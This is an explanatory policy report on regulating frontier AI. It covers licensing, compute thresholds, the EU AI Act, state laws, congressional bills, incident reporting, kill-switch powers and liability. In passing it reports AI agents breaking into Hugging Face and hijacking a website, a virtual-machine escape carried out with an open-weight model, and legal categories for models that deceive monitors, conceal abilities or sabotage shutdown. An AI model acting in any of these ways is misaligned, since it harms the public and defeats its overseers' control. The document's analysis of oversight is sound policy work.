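Lawmakers must also decide how precisely a licensing law should define "safe enough". The law could state a principle, such as that a developer must keep its model's weights secure, or a rule that lists the exact security measures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not yet know the best practice.

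They recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. More of the requirements should become rules over time, though a few could be rules from the start. For example, an agency might already know enough to specify how developers must report a stolen model, but it could only ask for a convincing argument that a model will not deceive its testers.

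This advice rests on seven stated assumptions. The most important one for licensing is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since a reviewer can find the weak point in a safety case without knowing how to write a better one. But principles give officials a lot of discretion, and the events of June 2026 suggest what discretion is like for a company when nobody has published the principles. Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. If developers cannot, the case for detailed rules is stronger.

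### Whether officials can judge the evidence

Guha and colleagues doubt that a government could hire and keep enough technical staff to set criteria, review applications and revoke licences. They also see a problem that more staff would not solve, because nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer applies for a licence. Crash tests, by contrast, imitate common road accidents, and medicines regulators have decades of data on how drugs damage the liver and know where to look for most of the likely harms. Several American agencies together employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, yet the stress tests that authorities ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

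A government could respond by building expertise before it demands licences. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) calls for more money for the federal office that evaluates frontier models. Bullock (2026) wants governments to avoid over-regulating for now while they build their ability to act later. Guha and colleagues suggest regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators have used sandboxes to learn about new technology before settling on rules.

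Delaying licensing also has a drawback, because regulators gain some expertise only when they have the power to refuse approval. The FDA can insist on particular testing methods because companies need its approval, and its standards developed alongside those of medical research. An agency that depends on voluntary cooperation sees what companies choose to show it. A narrow licence covering a handful of developers would let officials learn from a manageable number of real applications.

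### Who gains from the gate

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) makes this criticism of a federal framework that Anthropic has proposed. Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and safety reports, and if the law makes these a condition of release, a challenger must pay for them too before it can compete. Provos argues that exempting small companies only postpones the problem, because the rules begin to apply just as a challenger becomes a serious threat.

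The size of this effect is uncertain. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a compliance cost of $20 million would equal 2% of its research budget, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. Delay could do more damage, because a challenger with only one model earns nothing from it during the review, while an established rival can keep selling its earlier models. Medicine also gives reason for concern, since Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, though that figure includes research that companies would do anyway.

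The companies may also come to influence the regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. Anderljung and colleagues expected this danger and traced it partly to officials who know less than the companies they oversee. They suggest independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, rotation of staff, waiting periods before officials may join the industry, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. These measures would reduce the problem but not remove it, because only a few companies have the most relevant knowledge.

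Provos also argues that a gate binds law-abiding American companies while open-weight models spread beyond its reach. He carried out a complete virtual machine escape using GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that costs about a seventh to an eleventh as much per token as Fable 5. He is largely right that a licence for American models will achieve little against abilities that open-weight models already have. His argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because a gate can give defenders time before open models catch up.

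He doubts that access to a model is the main obstacle to developing biological weapons. In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use mid-2025 models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. That result is reassuring about those models, but a licensing body has to assess later ones.

### How long a review takes

Between 1986 and 1992 the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug application, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. By 2018 the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Even ten months is longer than the usual gap between the leading AI companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up a licensing system would also take months if not years.

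A regulator can start reviewing a model before it is finished. In Avin's procedure, evaluators see saved copies throughout training, so at release they should have only the final version and its safeguards left to examine. Informal review in the United States has already been much faster than FDA review. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on June 26, 2026, at the government's request, and the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch by July 8, twelve days later. Without published standards, however, outsiders cannot tell how much officials checked in that time.

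### What people take a licence to mean

A licence can make people think a model is safer than the evidence showed. Customers may drop their precautions, and the developer's staff may stop examining the model's safety once it is approved. Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, before two crashes that killed 346 people.

Safety cases are open to the same mistake. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. A contractor had prepared the aircraft's safety case and an independent adviser had taken part, but the danger was still missed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

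An AI regulator could guard against this by having a separate team argue that the model is dangerous, and by publishing what the approval covers. A licence might state, for example, that reviewers checked whether the model would help customers with known biological weapons when they used it through the company's own servers, but did not examine what would happen if someone stole the weights. Customers and insurers would then know which precautions they still had to take themselves.

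## How proposals, laws and bills combine the layers

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, combines thresholds, capability limits and licences. Its first phase, Phase 0, is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence for twenty years. Countries would write these rules into their own law immediately, and later phases would add international institutions and more research on keeping powerful AI under human control.

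The European and American laws on frontier models require much less than the proposals. They use thresholds to pick out developers, who must then assess risks and report incidents, but they do not make anyone apply for a licence. The bills before the US Congress would require more than these laws but less than the proposals.

### Four bans and three licences

*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists four safety conditions for Phase 0. No AI may improve other AIs, and none may be capable of breaking out of its environment. No AI may be "unbounded", meaning that nobody can make a convincing safety case that it will not use its dangerous abilities. The last condition limits general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks.

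ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a national regulator that would enforce these bans and issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. A cloud provider or data centre running above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, although approval would be automatic if the product added no significant ability.

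The second and third licences make the first harder to evade. The compute licence makes it hard to train a large model in secret. A data centre running just below 10¹⁷ operations a second, about the full output of a hundred H100 chips, would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ operations. The application licence covers changes made after training. Without it, a company could train an approved model further on records of successful break-ins and sell the result without the regulator ever examining it.

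The bans are meant to cover models that the thresholds miss. They apply regardless of how much compute a developer used, so a small company that copied a stronger system would still break the law if its model could escape onto other networks. The regulator could then revoke the developer's licences, delete the system and pursue criminal charges.

But the regulator can enforce the ban only against models it finds. Below 10²⁵ operations, nobody applies for a training licence or submits a plan, so officials would probably learn of a breach from an accident, a whistleblower or the model's publication. In the earlier illustration, 20 of every 100 dangerous models fell below the threshold, and about five more got past the test and the review. If officials found a quarter of those 20 in time, 15 would still get through, and the total would fall from about 25 to about 20. The ban therefore helps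 much less than its wording suggests, unless the regulator also has a way to look for small dangerous models.

The ban on AIs that improve other AIs has attracted particular criticism. *A Narrow Path* forbids an AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", but lets a coding assistant correct typing errors or write trivial functions. *Critique of The Narrow Path* gives the example of a function that searches for good training settings. A programmer could write it alone, but often edits a model's draft instead. It is unclear how much time the model must save before its role becomes major. The critique predicts that the rule would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and that laboratories would fight it because it interferes with their basic work.

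ControlAI aims the ban particularly at systems that people did not write directly. This excludes ordinary software but covers every large language model, because a model's weights are set by training rather than by a programmer. The objection is a good one, and a government could drop this ban while keeping the rest of the plan. The training licence would still cover very large runs, whether people or AI systems had done the research behind them. But the government would lose protection against rapid improvement in models below the threshold, where the rest of the plan is also weakest.

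An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds, decide which abilities require a licence and order shutdowns. The board could then change the rules without new legislation. But nearly every layer would depend on the board, so if it were badly informed or too close to the companies, it could weaken all of them together.

### European duties without a licence

The European Union's AI Act uses the same training compute threshold as ControlAI's training licence, 10²⁵ operations, but it imposes duties on developers who cross the threshold rather than making them wait for permission. They must test the model, including by having people deliberately try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these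 models.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

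The act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it does not prohibit models from reaching any particular level of capability. A voluntary code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, partly fills that gap. Companies that sign it must examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and agree not to release a model that exceeds those limits. They also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

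A company that signs the code sets its own capability limit, tests its own model against it and decides whether the model has passed. The Commission can check this work and act on what it finds, but the company does not have to wait for its answer before releasing the model. A check after release is often good enough for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but it is of little use for one with published weights.

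### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a higher threshold and lighter duties. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

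Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no official can halt a release. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be at least 3%.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban, which was the closest that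 either state's law came to a capability limit.

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by OpenAI to copy the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then bar states from adding their own rules. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks.

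That consensus covers only part of a layered system. Employees, journalists and prosecutors can hold a company to its published framework, but if the company chose a weak standard, it can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

### What Washington asks for now

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety on 29 September 2026 with President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

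An outside auditor could notice problems that a company's managers overlook or prefer to ignore. But the company hires the auditor and can leave a voluntary accord, so the auditor is a weaker layer than an inspector with legal powers. The accord also doesn't cover developers that did not sign it.

No federal statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, but in practice officials can hold one back, as they did in June with Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

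A company planning a launch in December 2026 has no legal duty to wait for officials' informal review, but has reason to fear what may happen if they object. Nobody has published a compute threshold, a list of required tests or a deadline for the review, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection it gives.

### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). On 23 July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. A Senate draft in September combined a legal duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington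 block unsafe models*).

State laws add a layer of protection because a state attorney general may still bring a case if a federal agency misses or ignores a violation. By December the politics had changed, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

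The July version of the FRONTIER Act begins with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and then sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also write a safety framework covering release and internal use, and undergo an annual independent audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

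That audit would check only whether the company followed its framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. A company that tested for hacking every three months, as it promised, could pass the audit even if a verifier would find that its tests could not have detected a capable hacker.

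Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three December proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It contains what Hashim and colleagues call a "full-on licensing regime", under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under the revised FRONTIER Act. Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", and its opening lines give no numerical threshold.

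Approval requirements and veto powers produce different results when the regulator is slow or short of staff. Suppose that companies finish twenty advanced models in a year and the regulator can examine only fifteen before their planned release dates. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval for each release, the other five would be delayed. Under a bill that only lets the regulator block releases, they would go on sale unexamined, leaving the public less protected.

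The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

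The draft places testing before internal use, so it covers the period before release that a release licence misses. Evaluators inside the company could also see failed tests and disputed results that never reach a written application. They might grow close to the staff they work with every day, so the regulator would need to rotate them or have others check their conclusions.

The draft also contains the only capability limit in the three proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as compute. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues point out would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. ControlAI wants the law itself to contain a similar ban,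 whereas the SAFE AI Act would leave the decision to officials, who could adjust the rule as evidence came in or never impose one.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall to about a fifth of its starting level in that time. Until the other measures began, the government could stop a model it already knew to be dangerous, but it would lack the new evaluators who might identify such a model.

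### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

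Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The laboratory could pay its evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but they might still feel pressure to please the laboratory in the hope of another contract. Evaluators assigned by the regulator would be more independent.

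Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced. He argued that it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. For example, a court might read a law listing the conditions for blocking a model as ruling out a block in other cases. That could restrict officials who now rely on broader powers, as they did in June. Hashim also feared that passing a weak bill would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one.

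The numbers are not unusual. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk, and its emergency power also requires the risk to be imminent (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). California uses the same figures, but only to define the risks that companies must plan for and report. It is reasonable to require that much harm before a company has to write a plan, but much riskier to require it before anyone may intervene, especially if the bill also removes state laws that could have served as another layer.

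Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that it had promoted openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill after safety advocates objected, one of whom described the reaction as "viscerally angry".

### The regimes side by side

The table shows which tools each regime uses. Hashim and colleagues give no compute threshold for any of the three December proposals, so the figure for the FRONTIER Act comes from the July version.

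| Regime | Threshold | Capability limit | Licence | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | 10²⁵ FLOP for training; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for data centres | Four bans, at any level of compute | Training, compute and application licences | Shutdown orders; deletion; prosecution |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; Commission can add models below it | None in the act; signatories of the code set their own | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
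| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | None | None | Incident reports; fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | None | None | Incident reports; fines |
| White House accord | Applies to companies that signed | None reported | None | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP in July version | None reported | None | Power to block or suspend |
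| MONITOR Act | No number reported | None reported | Approval before release | Power to block |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No number reported | Optional bounds on growth in capabilities | No formal licence, but government tests before use | Power to block; emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | No number reported | None reported | None | Power to block if the risk is imminent and very large |

The column for capability limits is nearly empty. Lawmakers have been much more willing to make companies look for dangerous abilities than to ban any, probably because a ban requires them to define the ability in advance. In the licence column, only ControlAI and Schiff would make a developer wait for formal approval.

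### One hacking model under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains its largest model so far, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days. In sealed tests, the finished model breaks into a well-defended copy of a corporate network in 30 of 100 attempts. The company plans to sell access to the model as a coding assistant, with filters that block requests for help with attacks.

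ControlAI's rules would apply before training began. The planned run is six times the threshold, so the company would need a training licence. The run would also need about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, some seventy times the limit for an unlicensed data centre. An official reading the application could not know how good the model would become at hacking. Once the tests revealed its hacking ability, the ban on systems that can escape their environment or reach outside networks would probably apply. The company would have to remove the ability or convince the regulator that the model could not use it to escape. Filters on customers' requests would do neither, since the model might act without a request.

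In Europe the company could train the model without permission, but would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would cross 10²⁵ operations. It would then have to test the model, reduce the risks and secure the weights. If it had signed the code of practice, it would also have to compare the hacking results with its own limit. Neither the act nor the code sets a maximum success rate, so a rate of 30 in 100 could be acceptable at one company and too high at another. The company could launch the model if it decided that its filters were good enough, but the Commission could later require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

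The model falls outside California's law because 6 × 10²⁵ is only 60% of the threshold. Since the company has never trained a larger model, it is not a frontier developer, despite its revenue. If it used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the company would have to publish a safety framework and a report on the model. The same would be true in New York from January.

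Even then, the framework might contain little about the most likely misuse. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed the model step by step would fall outside that part of the definition. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a hundred separate attacks that each did $50 million in damage would not meet the $1 billion threshold, even though the total would be $5 billion.

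The White House accord would apply only if the company were one of the six that signed, and it would then need an outside auditor by the end of December. Officials might also informally ask the company to delay the launch, as they asked OpenAI. Their decision would depend on what they had heard about the model, and the company could not predict it from any published number.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the model would again be too small to be covered. The emergency power probably would not help, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one coming from a frontier developer's frontier model. If the company had trained enough to be covered, the bill would deal with hacking better than California's law, since it lists help with cyber weapons alongside the other kinds. But it also counts only harm from a single incident, so the hundred smaller attacks would still not qualify. The revised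 bill might differ on these points.

The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it, if the model were large enough to count as "advanced". It would count under a threshold of 10²⁵ but not under one of 10²⁶. The company's own staff could use the model in the meantime, unless the bill also required approval for internal use.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend mostly on the launch date. If the company finished the model during the first 18 months, the government would have to learn about the hacking results some other way and then use its emergency power. After those 18 months, government evaluators would run their own tests before the company's engineers could start using the model, assuming again that the law covered it. The evaluators might find that the model succeeded more often with better tools than the company had given it, and the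 Commerce Secretary could then block the release. Bounds on capability growth would do little, because the model could stay within a limit on overall progress and still be unusually good at hacking.

Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks among the risks that can justify a block, so the argument would be about how large and how near the danger was. Suppose the evaluators estimated a 5% chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion in the model's first year on sale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the draft gives a figure for the damage but none for how likely the damage must be. The company could argue that a 5% chance over a year is not an imminent risk, while the government could reply that the risk becomes imminent on the day of release.

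A second company that trains an equally capable model later might need much less compute. If the amount required falls to a third every year, it drops from 6 × 10²⁵ to below 10²⁵ in about 20 months. The second company would then need no training licence under ControlAI's plan, and Europe's duties for developers of models with systemic risk would not apply automatically. They could still apply if the Commission noticed the model and designated it. ControlAI's bans would also still apply, but the regulator would have to discover the model's hacking ability without a licence application to prompt a check.

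## Layers that act after approval

Thresholds, capability limits and licences mostly act before anything has gone wrong, so they belong to the first of the five reactor levels, where designers try to prevent failures. A law that contains only these measures can have a dozen requirements and still lack depth, because once a dangerous model gets past them all, nobody is responsible for noticing the harm, stopping it or limiting the damage. A layer that does one of those jobs is a backstop. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, caused harm before any release decision, so even a perfect release licence would have come too late to prevent it.

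### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global one, and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. They write the chance that a given danger causes extinction as:

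chance of extinction = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. Unlike the product rule for independent safeguards, this calculation holds even when the layers depend on one another, because g and e apply only to cases that have already got past the earlier layers. But someone still has to estimate g and e for those cases, which may well be the hardest ones.

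Halving any of the three numbers halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending money wherever it buys the most halvings, and they expect each layer to become more expensive to improve as the easy measures run out. Suppose the first halving at any layer costs $1 million and each further halving there costs twice as much as the one before. A government that spends $7 million on prevention alone gets three halvings (1 + 2 + 4) and cuts the risk to an eighth. If it spreads the money over all three layers, it gets five (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) and cuts the risk to one thirty-second.

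The advice has exceptions. A very small budget may be best spent on one layer, and some layers are ineffective against some dangers. Little can stop the damage from a large asteroid from spreading after impact, so money for that danger should go to prevention and resilience. The calculation also covers only extinction. A government that worries about smaller disasters too has some reason to favour prevention, because every disaster must get past prevention and few reach the last layer.

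For AI, response means detecting an incident and stopping the model, while resilience means that hospitals, power grids and banks can keep working despite damage.

### Finding out that something has gone wrong

Officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own requirements. In each case, the developer must report when an event defined in the law occurs.

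The deadlines matter a great deal when harm spreads by itself. If an attack doubles the number of computers it affects every two days, it grows almost threefold in New York's 72 hours and about 180-fold in California's 15 days. A company could take the full 15 days to report an attack that destroyed only data, because California's 24-hour rule would not apply. The European Union's AI Act sets no number of days for general-purpose models with systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that developers report incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay".

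Defining a reportable incident has proved harder than setting the deadline for reporting it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three categories require actual harm to people or property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside all four categories.

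They also point out that the conditions for reporting are circular, because officials would often need an investigation to learn whether a model had deceived anyone, yet the report is supposed to provide the facts that would prompt that investigation. When a report is due, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report anything likely to change the government's view of the risk before it does harm, such as a security failure or an unexpected ability in biology or hacking. Most of these reports could be periodic, which would keep the cost down, and agencies would have powers to investigate further.

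A broader reporting duty still needs to define which incidents it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the United States still has not settled which incidents the law covers. European law has had similar trouble. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software-sharing service, and has not said whether it told the European AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials knew for weeks before the public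 found out in September.

### Powers to halt a model

Almost as soon as it became law, the SAFE AI Act would give the US Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt dangerous models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a similar power covering a model's development and internal use as well as its release. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would normally need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding. Either bill would let officials with enough evidence act before anyone was hurt.

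A legal power is of little use if a company cannot quickly switch its model off. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. These would be useful when a sudden shutdown might itself disrupt a hospital or a power grid.

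The Secretary could order any of the main measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by a model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

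A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $200 million a day from its models might decide to pay, since that is a tenth of its income. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

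Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because an incident must already have happened. Concealment and loss of control can count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, so in those cases the Secretary could still act before any harm occurs. But all four kinds of incident exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and other structured testing. Testers are the people most likely to catch a model hiding its abilities, but the Secretary could not act on what they found. It is debatable whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an evaluation but did its damage outside it.

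The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that kept its only powerful model for its own research would not be covered, nor would a start-up with no sales.

| Backstop | Trigger | Who acts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's incident reports | Critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
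| EU incident reports on models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Developer | Without undue delay |
| SAFE AI Act order | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Power available almost at once after the law passes |
| FRONTIER Act order, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Provisional order possible on a preliminary finding |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Covered incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed deadline; an appeal does not suspend the order |
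| Liability | Harm that has occurred | Injured party, then a court | Often years |

### Who can carry out the order

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models within hours of a government order. This is good evidence that a cooperative company can quickly halt a model running on computers it controls. But the case was easy because neither model resisted being shut down, and few customers could have come to depend on models that had only just gone on sale.

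Published weights are the hardest case, because an order to the developer does not affect other people's copies. The same is true of stolen weights, or of a model that has copied itself to somebody else's machines. Officials would then have to act through the data centres running the copies, if they could find them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and may not be possible. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but their inventory of the tools is also useful to readers who do not share that goal. They rate tracking chip shipments and imposing controls at data centres as technically ready. Built-in chip features to report a chip's location or restrict its use have no working prototypes. They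 want governments to build such tools before an emergency, since nobody could design and install them during one.

People also need to prepare. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone knows what evidence would trigger a shutdown and who may order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that a disaster must not be able to disable the response to it, so they advise against keeping the plans for a power failure on a computer. Similarly, if an AI company lets its models help run its data centres, its staff need a way to cut the power without going through the models, and they should practise using it.

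### Making developers pay

Liability helps victims only after the harm, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Under ordinary American rules, a victim usually has to show that the company was at fault. California's case over the Hugging Face break-in appears to rest on fault. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

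Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes, no matter how careful the developer was. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes applying this rule to AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, by treating its creation and operation as an abnormally dangerous activity. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

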